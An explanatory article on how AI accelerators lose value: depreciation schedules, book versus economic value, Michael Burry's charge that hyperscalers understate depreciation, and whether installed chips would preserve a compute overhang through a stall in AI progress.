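# How long AI accelerators keep their value, and whether a compute overhang would last through a stall

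## What accelerators, depreciation and a compute overhang are

An AI accelerator is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. Companies that buy accelerators usually spread the cost over five or six years in their accounts. Chip designers release better chips about every year, and in 2025 critics said that companies were assuming far too long a life for the ones they own. The dispute is mostly about profits, but it also bears on whether, if AI progress stalled for some years, the huge stock of chips already installed would lose its usefulness or remain available for a sudden resumption.

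### Chips and how to count them

The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design their own. Developers use accelerators to train models and to run them. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until it predicts a large body of data well. Training the biggest models takes thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer queries is called inference, and a handful of chips can be enough to run one copy. The same chip can often do either job.

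The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, for the purposes of this dispute, Oracle. Neoclouds are smaller companies, such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out accelerators. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from hyperscalers or neoclouds.

A plain count of chips is of little use, because a new chip does several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, gives capacity in H100-equivalents instead, after the Nvidia chip that was the most common accelerator in 2023 and 2024:

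capacity = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit arithmetic operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This ratio is based on the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ. The sales estimates are also rough, and most of their 90% intervals span a factor of about two.

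By this measure, the installed stock, meaning all accelerators in place and able to run, was about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated this in May 2026, starting from some 20 million sold and assuming that chips start operating about three months after they are sold. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. The stock has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

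Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total. This makes little difference while sales grow this fast, because recent purchases far exceed older ones. It would matter much more in a stall, when there would be few recent purchases and retirements would account for most of the change in the total.

### Cost, price and work

Depreciation spreads the purchase cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, the accounting professor Rajgopal (2026) gives the example of a company that buys a chip for $40,000. If the company expects to use the chip for four years, it charges $10,000 a year against its profits. If it expects to use the same chip for eight years, it charges $5,000 a year and reports higher profits. The investor Michael Burry complains that the largest technology companies assume too long a life for their equipment, and he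 estimates that they will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

Book value is what the company paid, less the depreciation it has charged so far. After three years the four-year company carries its chip at $10,000 and the eight-year company at $25,000. Book value also depends on how the charges are spread over the years. Straight-line depreciation, as in the example, charges the same amount each year. A front-loaded four-year schedule might charge $16,000, $12,000, $8,000 and $4,000, which would leave a book value of $24,000 after one year, compared with $30,000 under the straight-line schedule.

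None of these figures is an estimate of what a buyer would pay, which Rajgopal calls the exit value. Rajgopal warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and swings with shortages and gluts. Exit value can even rise while book value falls. In May 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that rents for the H100 had risen 20% during the year and rents for the older A100 had risen 15% (Duprey, 2026, *What Nvidia’s CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand*). Rents are not sale prices, but what a buyer will pay depends on the rent a chip can earn. Over those same months, owners were recording further depreciation, which lowered the chips' book value.

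The work a chip can do is a third thing. Suppose a new chip also costs $40,000 and does four times the work. Buying the old chip's amount of work now costs $10,000 (Rajgopal calls this replacement value), and the old chip's owner faces competitors with much cheaper computing. The old chip still performs as many operations per second as it did on the day it arrived. People who say that a chip has "lost three quarters of its value" may mean any of these things, and an argument about leftover computing capacity depends on which they mean.

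### Four meanings of a chip's life

The word "life" is just as slippery.

- Accounting life is the number of years over which a company depreciates a chip; company filings call it "useful life".
- Physical life is the time until a chip fails and nobody can return it to service.
- Frontier life is the time from a chip's release to its last use in training one of the largest models of the day.
- Economic life is the time during which running a chip earns more than it costs to run, including what its power and space could earn otherwise.

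The last cost can make it worth unplugging an old chip that still covers its operating cost (power, cooling, space and upkeep, but not the purchase price) every month, if a new chip in its place would earn more from the same electricity. So a chip's economic life depends on what other chips are on sale.

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all lengthened the depreciation schedules for their servers from three or four years to six in the first half of the 2020s, according to theCUBE Research. An Nvidia A100 bought at launch in 2020 and depreciated over six years reached a book value of zero in 2026.

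Its frontier life was shorter. Epoch AI counts a model as a frontier model if it ranks among the ten largest by training compute at publication, and considers a chip to have left the frontier once seven months pass without a new frontier model trained on it. The A100 has left the frontier by that test. For the five designs since 2017's V100 that have done so, the time from release to last frontier use ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years, with a median of 3.9.

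The A100 still earns money. In August 2026 CoreWeave disclosed a new contract for A100 capacity that runs into 2029, nine years after the design came out, as Tom's Hardware reported in *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. The individual chips may be younger than that, depending on when CoreWeave installed them. The customer also signed when computing was in short supply, and the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다*, attributes the continued use of old chips to that shortage.

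Nobody knows how long an A100 can physically last, because none has been running long enough to tell. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, cites a research cluster with 448 A100s, where the operators replaced cards at a rate of 0.36% a year over 895 days, but chips may fail faster as they age.

General estimates of chip life made before the 2026 shortage look short compared with this case. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) quotes one expert, DeStefano, who expected chips to break down after five to ten years but to be economic for only three to five. Another, Bader, gave them 18 to 24 months in training and around five more years in inference. One chip in one tight market doesn't refute either estimate, but it does show that years can separate the end of a chip's use in frontier training, the end of its depreciation and the end of its earning power.

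### Overhang

A compute overhang is computing capacity that could quickly be used for much larger AI training or deployment than anyone is currently doing. The idea comes up mostly in debates about whether pausing AI development would only lead to faster progress later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it as how much leading developers could quickly scale up training if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, and suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude.

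An overhang in this sense has two parts, the chips already installed and the better chips that money could buy when work resumes. If a developer's largest training run uses a tenth of the chips it could in principle bring together, the first part of its overhang is a factor of ten. Now suppose it makes no larger run for three years, while better chip designs cut the price of computing to a quarter of what it was. The same budget would then buy four times as much capacity, regardless of what has happened to the old chips.

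An owner can move installed chips to a new job as soon as their current users are off them, while new chips must first be manufactured and installed in a building with enough power. Installed chips can fail, or their owners can scrap them. Future chips will be better and cheaper only if somebody keeps funding their design during the stall, and they will be available only if somebody has the money to buy them afterwards. AI Impacts deliberately sets aside cheaper computing and sudden new funding as a separate cause of rapid scaling, but an estimate of what would be possible after a stall has to include them.

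The first part is already large, with or without a stall. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. At a third of that speed, 16 million H100-equivalents would perform 10²⁶ operations in under three hours. Nobody could do this, because the chips belong to many owners, sit in many places and are busy with experiments and customers. The size of an overhang therefore depends heavily on how many chips one developer could bring together, and how soon.

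More computing power also does not necessarily bring a proportionate jump in ability. In one of two simple models AI Impacts describes, a developer that resumes after a pause catches up with where it would have been. In the other, it continues at the old rate from where it stopped. The truth is somewhere between them, partly because developers do better at a very large training run if they have recently done a fairly large one.

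### The stall is a hypothesis

A stall is a period in which larger training runs stop bringing worthwhile gains, or in which developers don't make them because of a law or a lack of money. The cause affects how soon developers can use the overhang. They can use spare chips for larger runs as soon as a law lapses, but if those runs no longer bring worthwhile gains, the chips have no use at that scale until somebody finds a better method. Accelerators that have lost the use their owners bought them for are called stranded compute, and either kind of stall could create a lot of it.

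No stall was under way in late 2026. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, defines the loss as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so lower is better. OpenAI's figures, which overfeed.news lists in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and are now below 0.8. On Raschka's definition, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right continuation rises from 37% to 47%.

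*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), by three researchers at the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models tested on OpenAI's own unpublished code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Loss has also been falling at Anthropic, according to the curve published on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

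It is less certain how much of this is a true acceleration. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models improved a great deal by other means. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, but doubts it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader measures of capability show no such break in trend, and METR has offered a tentative explanation for the mismatch. Both measures kept rising, however, so they don't show a plateau either.

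gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then caught up fast by applying two years of accumulated research and a compute overhang. gw presents this as a default hypothesis, not an established fact. If it is right, something like a stall and release has already happened inside one company. It would still be poor evidence on whether chips keep their value, because the industry kept buying new ones throughout.

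### The erosion argument

The claim to be tested is that a stall would take care of its own overhang. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Accelerators lose their value within a few years.
2. An accelerator that has lost its value has lost its capability.
3. In a stall, owners do not replace their accelerators.
4. So within a few years of a stall's beginning, the compute overhang erodes.

Premise 1 can be true of market price but not of earning power, or true at the frontier but not elsewhere. Premise 2 is that a loss of value leads to a loss of computing capacity. This is clearly wrong for book value, since an A100 depreciated over six years can have a book value of zero and still have a paying customer until 2029. The premise is stronger if it refers to economic value, because owners switch off and eventually scrap chips that no longer cover their operating cost. That version needs evidence about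 what owners do with such chips when they have no new ones to replace them.

Premise 3 is also doubtful, because companies might stop making larger training runs but keep buying chips for inference. Even if all three premises held, they would cover only the installed part of the overhang. A developer with money could still buy any better chips released in the meantime.

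## How companies set depreciation schedules for AI servers

A server's accounting life is an estimate that a company's managers make when they buy the server and can revise later. Accounting rules limit what they may assume, but two companies with the same servers can follow the rules and still report quite different profits.

### From purchase price to yearly charge

Most large buyers of AI servers use straight-line depreciation, according to Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, an article from the newsletter Second Order. The formula is:

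yearly charge = (cost − residual value) ÷ accounting life

Residual value is what the company expects to get for the equipment when it has finished using it. If it is zero, the annual depreciation charge on $1 billion of servers is $333 million over three years, $200 million over five or $167 million over six. Moving from five years to six raises pre-tax profit by $33 million a year for the first five years and lowers it by $167 million in the sixth.

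Differences in residual value can offset differences in useful life. A company that buys $1,000 million of servers and plans to sell them after three years for half that price would charge ($1,000 million − $500 million) ÷ 3, or $167 million a year. A company that plans to keep the same servers for six years and then scrap them would also charge $167 million a year. Cooper (2026) makes this point in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, an article on the accounting website The Footnotes Analyst, to criticize comparisons that consider only useful lives.

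A standard way to front-load the charges is the sum-of-years-digits method. For a six-year life, the company adds 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 to get 21, then charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on. For a life of n years, the charge in year k is:

(cost − residual value) × (n − k + 1) ÷ (n × (n + 1) ÷ 2)

Here are the charges on $1 billion of servers with no residual value, in millions of dollars:

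| Year | Three years, straight-line | Five years, straight-line | Six years, straight-line | Six years, sum-of-years-digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 200 | 167 | 286 |
| 2 | 333 | 200 | 167 | 238 |
| 3 | 333 | 200 | 167 | 190 |
| 4 | 0 | 200 | 167 | 143 |
| 5 | 0 | 200 | 167 | 95 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 167 | 48 |

After three years, the front-loaded six-year schedule leaves a book value of $286 million, compared with $400 million under the five-year straight-line schedule. So the number of years alone doesn't determine how cautious a schedule is. Rajgopal writes that a company should ideally depreciate a chip in step with the value it gets from it, which would favor front-loading if a chip earns most of its rent while it is new.

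None of these charges is a payment, so book value gives an owner no direct reason to switch a server off. Suppose a company buys $1 billion of servers every January for many years, depreciates them over six years, and then stops buying. At the end of its last year of buying, its servers have a book value of $2.5 billion. Five years later their book value is zero, even if every server is still running.

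### Revisions and write-downs

When managers change their estimate of a server's useful life, they spread its remaining book value over the new remaining life and don't restate earlier years.

Changing the assumed life partway through therefore alters the annual charge more than assuming the new life from the start would have. For example, $1 billion of servers on a five-year schedule has a book value of $600 million after two years. If the company then extends the life to six years, four years remain and the annual charge falls from $200 million to $150 million. It would have been $167 million if the company had assumed six years from the start. If the company instead starts with a six-year schedule and cuts it to five after two years, the remaining book value is $667 million and the charge rises to $222 million a year for the last three years.

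Cooper considers this a real problem for investors, because a given year's depreciation charge then depends on past estimates as well as the present one. After an estimate changes, the charge isn't a good guide to what a year's use of the servers costs or to how much the company will have to spend on replacing them.

In a write-down, the company lowers the equipment's book value at once and records the difference as a loss. Under US rules, as Rajgopal describes them, the company first adds up the cash it expects from using the equipment and eventually disposing of it, without discounting later years. If the total is below book value, it writes the equipment down to fair value, roughly what a buyer would pay. International rules use a discounted value instead, so a dollar expected in four years counts for less than a dollar today.

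The difference matters for equipment that has become less profitable but still earns something. Suppose servers have a book value of $667 million and four years left, and the company expects them to bring in $180 million a year after operating costs. The undiscounted total is $720 million, which is more than the book value, so the company records no write-down under US rules. Discounted at 10% a year, the same cash is worth about $571 million, so a company under international rules would record a loss of about $96 million, unless it could sell the servers for more than $571 million. If the expected cash falls to $160 million a year, the undiscounted total is $640 million, which is less than the book value, so US rules also require a write-down. If a buyer would pay $450 million, the US company records a loss of $217 million.

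Companies usually run the impairment test on groups of assets, not single chips. Old accelerators that are no longer profitable can therefore go without a write-down as long as the rest of their group earns enough. The absence of write-downs is weak evidence that old chips are still worth their book value. A large write-down would be evidence of lower expected earnings, but the chips could keep running after it. Their owner would then report lower depreciation, because there would be less book value left to spread over their remaining life.

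### The company's own plans

Cooper explains that under both US and international rules, a chip's accounting life is the period over which the reporting company expects to use it. It is not supposed to be a forecast of when the chip will break, so a company that replaces its servers every three years and one that runs them for six can correctly assign different lives to identical machines.

This limits what anyone can infer from the schedules about leftover compute. A five-year life may mean that the company expects the servers to be useless after five years, or that it expects to sell them to somebody who will run them for another four. In the second case, the servers stay in the installed stock. Managers base the estimate on their replacement plans, so a stall that changed those plans could also change the accounting life.

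International accounting rules require a company to set a separate useful life for each part of an asset whose cost is significant relative to the whole, such as an aircraft's airframe, which may outlast the other parts. US rules do not require this, so a company need not give separate lives to the parts of a data center. The large operators do list buildings separately from servers, but a rack of AI servers also contains networking, power supplies and cooling, which may stay useful for longer than the accelerators.

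Suppose a company spends $1 billion on racks, of which $700 million buys accelerators that it will use for four years and $300 million buys other parts that it will use for eight. If it depreciates the two groups separately, the charge is $212.5 million a year for four years and then $37.5 million a year for another four. If it depreciates everything over the cost-weighted average life of 5.2 years, the charge is about $192 million a year. Although the average is correct, the company reports too little depreciation in the first four years. Cooper thinks the hyperscalers' accounts are more likely to contain this error than dishonest estimates, and that it may well make depreciation of AI infrastructure too low in the early years. The size of the error depends on how costs and lives differ within a rack, which the companies do not publish.

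### From three or four years to five or six

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle all lengthened the useful lives they assume for their servers, most of them more than once, according to Cooper.

In July 2022 Microsoft extended the depreciation period for its servers and network equipment from four years to six, one of the larger increases. It attributed the change to software that let it operate the equipment more efficiently and to advances in technology, according to the filing quoted by the financial research company Hudson Labs. In November 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was still arguing that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer, Rajgopal reports. CoreWeave went from five years to six in January 2023, which lowered its expenses that year by only $20 million because the company was still small. Amazon also went from five years to six in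 January 2024, which reduced its depreciation for the year by $3.2 billion and raised its net income by $2.5 billion, according to its annual report for 2024, which CapEdge's *Description of Business, Accounting Policies, and Supplemental Disclosures* reproduces.

Microsoft switched to a six-year schedule several months before the release of ChatGPT and the rush to buy accelerators that followed. Its experience then was mostly with ordinary servers, which, unlike accelerators, companies don't replace at the frontier every year or so. Six years may still be right for accelerators, but the original case for it drew little on experience with them.

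The table gives the useful lives companies were using as of October 5, 2026. Sean took them from each company's latest annual report, except for Oracle's, which is the range Cooper reports for the five big companies together.

| Company | Accounting life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, but five for a subset | Subset cut from six years to five, January 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most servers lengthened to 5.5 years, January 2025 |
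| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated in the report for 2025 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Lengthened from four years to six, July 2022 |
| Oracle | Five or six years | Lengthened in recent years |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Lengthened from five years to six, January 2023 |

All of these are useful lives for servers in general, because no company in Sean's survey reports GPUs separately. At the end of 2025, Meta had $98.0 billion of "servers and network assets", measured at cost, according to *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* from edgar.tools, a website that extracts data from company filings. Alphabet reports a broader category. edgar.tools (2026) lists $203.7 billion of "technical infrastructure" for Alphabet, of which about 60%, or about $122 billion, was servers and network equipment and the rest was mostly data center land and buildings. Outsiders can't tell how much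 of either company's total was spent on accelerators. Microsoft's range of two to six years would let it use a much shorter life for accelerators than for other servers, but outsiders can't tell from the range whether it does.

Meta's figure was $68.4 billion a year earlier, so the company added at least $29.6 billion of servers and network assets in 2025, about 30% of the year-end total. Much of this new equipment won't reach the end of its schedule until around 2030. Until then, it is a forecast that the equipment will stay in use for the last years of the schedule, and the main check on that forecast is experience with the far smaller numbers of accelerators bought around 2020.

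### Amazon and Meta move in opposite directions

On January 1, 2025, Amazon shortened the lives of some of its servers and Meta lengthened the lives of most of its own.

Amazon shortened the useful life of a subset of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, a year after it had extended the life of its servers from five years to six. In its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, Amazon attributes the change to the faster pace of technology development, particularly in AI and machine learning. The change increased depreciation for 2025 by $1.4 billion and reduced net income by $1.0 billion, mostly in the cloud business. Amazon does not say which machines are in the subset, but its stated reason suggests AI servers.

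The subset of equipment on the five-year schedule seems to have grown quickly. Amazon first expected the change to reduce its 2025 operating income by about $0.7 billion, counting only equipment it already had at the end of 2024. The final figure of $1.4 billion also covers equipment it bought during 2025. If the first estimate held, the new purchases account for the other $0.7 billion. Moving from a six-year to a five-year schedule adds one thirtieth of the purchase price to annual depreciation, and equipment bought evenly through the year is in use for half the year on average. So $0.7 billion of extra depreciation would correspond to about $42 billion of new equipment. This rough figure suggests that Amazon now applies the shorter life to a large part of what it buys.

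Amazon also decided, mainly in the last quarter of 2024, to retire some servers and networking equipment early. A company that does this must charge the remaining book value over the short time the equipment has left. CapEdge puts the accelerated depreciation and related charges at about $920 million in that quarter, with roughly another $0.6 billion expected in 2025. The $920 million was charged before the shorter life took effect and is separate from the $1.4 billion.

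Amazon also attributed the early retirements to the pace of technology, and did not say that the machines were failing. The episode is therefore good evidence that owners will retire equipment early when much better equipment is on sale, but it is little help in predicting what they would do without that option. Amazon was buying heavily at the time. It did not say how many of the retired machines held accelerators, or whether it scrapped or sold them.

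From the same date, Amazon also lengthened the useful life of certain heavy equipment from ten years to thirteen. It expected this third change to add about $0.9 billion to operating income in 2025, mostly outside its cloud business. Together, the three changes were expected to reduce operating income that year by about $0.4 billion, much less than the server changes alone would have.

Meta extended the useful life of most of its servers and network assets to 5.5 years. In January 2025 it estimated that this would lower its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Its annual report, as quoted by Hudson Labs, put the reduction at $2.92 billion and the resulting gain in net income at $2.59 billion. These figures cover only equipment in service at the end of 2024, so the comparable Amazon figure is the first estimate of $0.7 billion, not the $1.4 billion.

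Such a small extension can save so much partly because a revision affects only the remaining book value, and so has its greatest effect on old equipment. Servers that cost $1 billion and are four years into a five-year schedule have $200 million of book value left. With an extra half year, the company spreads this over 18 months instead of 12, and the next year's charge falls by a third, to $133 million. For servers only one year into the schedule, the same extension lowers the charge by 11%.

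Some commentators took Amazon's and Meta's opposite moves as proof that managers choose useful lives to suit their profits, which fitted Burry's charge that the whole industry was understating depreciation. Cooper disagrees, because the rules require each company to base its estimate on its own plans, which can differ. They might differ here because Amazon rents computing to customers, who can ask for newer chips, while Meta, as Rajgopal notes, does not, and can move an old server to any internal job it still does well. Neither company has published enough about its replacement plans for an outsider to check this explanation.

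Amazon and Meta also ended up with similar schedules, although they moved in opposite directions. Amazon settled on five years for some equipment and six for the rest, and Meta on 5.5 years for most of its equipment. Neither went back to three or four years. Using five years instead of 5.5 adds about $18 million a year to the depreciation expense on $1 billion of servers.

Cooper also argues that managers have a reason to choose realistic useful lives, because if they set a life too long, they must eventually either shorten it and report higher depreciation, or retire the equipment early and report a loss. Amazon did both within a few months, so this check works to some extent, but it works late. Amazon had already reported the $3.2 billion benefit of the longer life for 2024 when it changed course. Cooper acknowledges that companies may also leave losses from retiring equipment early out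 of the adjusted profit figures that many investors look at, which weakens the incentive.

### Microsoft's change of July 2026 was to buildings

On its July 29, 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was extending the accounting lives of its data center and office buildings from 15 years to 25, effective July 1. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, announced no change for the servers inside the data centers. Hudson Labs lists the life of Microsoft's servers and network equipment as two to six years in each of the company's last three financial years.

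On a $1 billion building, yearly depreciation falls from $67 million to $40 million, but Hood expected only a minimal benefit to operating income in the year to June 2027. Buildings are a modest share of Microsoft's spending. About two thirds of its $41 billion of capital expenditure in the previous quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs (ordinary processors) and GPUs.

The greater effect was on reported investment. Microsoft leases many of its data centers, and it counts finance leases as capital expenditure but not operating leases. Broadly, a lease is a finance lease if it lasts for most of the asset's remaining life. A 15-year lease covers all of a building's 15-year life, but only 60% of a 25-year life. More of Microsoft's future leases will therefore be operating leases, and the company adjusted its expected capital expenditure for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion. Hood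 said its investment plans for the year had not otherwise changed.

Microsoft's announcement shows how differently the company views buildings and servers, but it isn't evidence that accelerators last longer than people thought. A building with a 25-year life could house four successive sets of servers on six-year schedules. If companies stopped buying new chips during a stall, the powered buildings would still be there for anyone who wanted to install chips later, which would remove one of the delays in restarting.

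The next revisions may take effect in January 2027, when Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and CoreWeave start their next financial year. Each of the dated changes described here took effect at or near the start of the company's financial year. A company may not disclose such a change until it reports its annual results some weeks after the change takes effect, as Meta did in 2025.

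## The 2025 charge that long schedules overstate profits

Before Michael Burry, others had said that technology companies were writing off AI servers too slowly. Usvyatsky (2025), in *Depreciation of GPUs*, recalls arguing in July 2024 that six-year lives might prove unsustainable as data centers moved from ordinary processors to GPUs. The Economist also raised the issue some weeks before Burry did, according to the blog post *Mind The GAAP Again* (2026). But Burry was famous for betting against subprime mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, and his criticism made the issue a public dispute.

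### Burry's argument

On November 10, 2025, Burry wrote on X that the hyperscalers were inflating their profits by assuming unrealistically long lives for their chips. He called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", as Li reports in *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry accuses AI hyperscalers of artificially boosting earnings*. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Nvidia's chips have a product cycle of two to three years.
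2. A chip's useful life can't be much longer than its product cycle.
3. The hyperscalers assume five or six years, so they charge too little depreciation while the chips are new.
4. From 2026 through 2028, the shortfall will come to about $176 billion.

Burry's own wording was weaker than step 2. He wrote that buying huge numbers of chips with a short product cycle should not lead a company to lengthen the lives it assumes. Somebody could agree with that and conclude only that the old four-year schedules were right. To get a shortfall as large as Burry's, most readers have assumed he meant the stronger claim. The National Law Review, for instance, describes the $176 billion as the effect of replacing four-to-six-year schedules with two-to-three-year ones.

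If "product cycle" means the time between releases, the stronger claim implies that a chip has a useful life of about a year, which nobody in the dispute believes. Burry himself has pointed out in his newsletter that the time between releases is now about a year, down from 18 to 24 months, according to MBI Deep Dives' *The Depreciation Battleground*. People keep a phone for several years even though its maker releases a new one every year. A short product cycle can shorten a chip's useful life only if the new chips reduce what the old ones earn, and showing that they do takes separate evidence.

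Burry's figures covered Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle. He estimated that by 2028 Oracle would overstate its earnings by 26.9% and Meta by 20.8%, so Meta would report about $121 for every $100 it had really earned. He also pointed out that the average life these companies assumed had risen from 3.6 years in 2020 to about 5.7, according to the investment research firm Altimetry. He published little about how he reached his total. His posts on X did not include a forecast of each company's purchases, and it is unclear whether he applied the shorter life to ordinary servers as well. In *The Useful Life Question*, Parker shares many of Burry's concerns as an investor but advises against adopting the dollar figure without a model linking each company's future purchases to its depreciation schedule.

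The companies did lengthen their depreciation schedules. Fortune (2025) checked Meta's filings and confirmed that Meta had done so, and the companies have disclosed how much they gained. Microsoft expected its 2022 extension to add $3.7 billion to its operating income in the first year, and Alphabet's extension lowered its depreciation by $3.9 billion in 2023, according to Parker. With Amazon's $3.2 billion in 2024 and Meta's $2.9 billion in 2025, the first-year effects total about $14 billion.

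Burry's estimate averages $59 billion a year, more than four times as much. The companies now own far more equipment, and Burry was apparently comparing their schedules with ones shorter than the three or four years they used to assume.

### Why the gap stays open

Suppose companies buy $300 billion of chips that will be useful for exactly three years and then have no resale value. Spread over those three years, the cost is $100 billion a year. If the companies assume the chips will last six years, they record a cost of only $50 billion a year. They understate the cost by $50 billion a year for the first three years, then overstate it by the same amount for the next three, when the chips are no longer useful. The total over the six years is $300 billion either way.

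With a single purchase, then, the error corrects itself. If the companies keep buying, they record the late depreciation on old chips in the same years that they record too little on new ones. The table shows the net understatement of depreciation, in billions of dollars, for three patterns of buying, assuming a full year's depreciation in the year of purchase. A negative number means the companies are recording too much depreciation.

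| Year | $300 billion once | $300 billion every year | $300 billion, growing 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 113 |
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 191 |
| 4 | −50 | 100 | 188 |
| 5 | −50 | 50 | 185 |
| 6 | −50 | 0 | 182 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 227 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 284 |

If purchases are level, the gap closes in the sixth year, because by then the companies are overcharging for as many old chips as they are undercharging for new ones. If purchases grow, there are always more new chips than old ones. The general rule for these two schedules is:

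understatement = (average purchases in the last three years − average purchases in the three years before that) ÷ 2

The understatement therefore depends on growth. With steady growth of 25% a year, it eventually grows by 25% a year too, and companies can report overstated profits for as long as the boom lasts.

If the growing companies in the table buy nothing after year six, the gap shrinks to $36 billion in year seven and then reverses. In year nine they charge $372 billion in depreciation on chips that would all be useless by then if chips last three years. A stall in chip buying would therefore expose the whole accumulated error within a few years, probably when revenue was disappointing as well. Burry expects it to appear as very large write-downs, according to Deep News' *"Big Short" Investor Burry Responds to NVIDIA Memo* (2025).

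The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the size of Burry's estimate. Microsoft expected capital expenditure of about $175 billion in calendar 2026. If two thirds of that goes on short-lived equipment, as in the quarter before it gave this figure, that is about $117 billion. Depreciating it over six years instead of three would lower the annual charge by about $19 billion, or by a total of $49 billion by the end of 2028 if the purchases are spread evenly through 2026. One year's purchases by one company would then account for more than a quarter of Burry's $176 billion. This somewhat overstates Microsoft's part, because some of the money goes on ordinary processors and Microsoft may already use a shorter life for its accelerators. Still, $176 billion would now look too low for the five companies together if three years were the right life, though that assumption is the weak point in the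 argument.

### Nvidia's memo and Burry's answer

Nvidia replied in late November 2025 with a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts that named Burry at the start (Dubach 2025, *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*). Most of the memo addressed other complaints, such as Nvidia's investments in its own customers. On depreciation, Nvidia wrote that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because that matches how long the chips last and how heavily customers use them in practice. It added that A100s were still running at high utilization and earning strong "contribution margins", according to Webull's *How Fast Does an AI Chip Depreciate*. A contribution margin is a chip's revenue minus the direct costs of running it, which don't include the purchase price.

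The first half of this reply is weak evidence. Burry complained that customers had chosen the wrong number of years, and Nvidia answered partly by reporting the number they had chosen. The margins on A100s are more relevant, because they suggest that at least one design had an economic life of more than three years. Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, since customers pay more for chips they expect to keep. Burry had an interest too, because he held options that would pay off if Nvidia's share price fell.

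Burry answered in his newsletter that Nvidia had rebutted claims he had never made. He wrote that he had not accused Nvidia of depreciating its own equipment too slowly, since it designs chips and owns relatively little equipment. He also said he was worried that newer chip designs would become obsolete between 2026 and 2028, but was not worried about old ones such as the A100.

Burry is right about Nvidia's own equipment, but that answers only part of the memo, which also dealt with customers' schedules. His point about newer chips is more important. In the A100's first years, new chips came out more slowly and, from 2023 on, computing was in severely short supply. A chip from 2025 will compete with more new designs by the time it is four years old. But this argument is narrower than the one in his first post, which claimed that the short product cycle alone showed the schedules were too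 long. It is a forecast about particular chips, and nobody can check most of it before 2028. So far, rents for older chips have contradicted him, as Duprey (2026) argues in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*.

### A chip can be busy and worth little

Several critics made a simpler objection than Nvidia's. The investor David Friedberg, a former Google executive, said that chips seven or eight years old were still running at full utilization, according to Benzinga's *Michael Burry Hits Back At Critics* (2025). Burry replied that this "confuses physical utilization with value creation". He wrote that airlines keep old planes for the Thanksgiving and Christmas rush, but that those planes are only marginally profitable and not worth much. He added that an A100 uses two to three times as much power as an H100 for the same number of operations, which raises its electricity costs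 by the same factor.

This is a good reply to Friedberg but a weaker defense of a three-year schedule. Under US rules, as Usvyatsky explains them, useful life is the period over which the company expects the equipment to bring it economic benefit. A plane that makes a little money every Thanksgiving still brings some benefit, so those years belong to its useful life. The example shows that the airline should have charged most of the plane's cost in the years when the plane flew every day.

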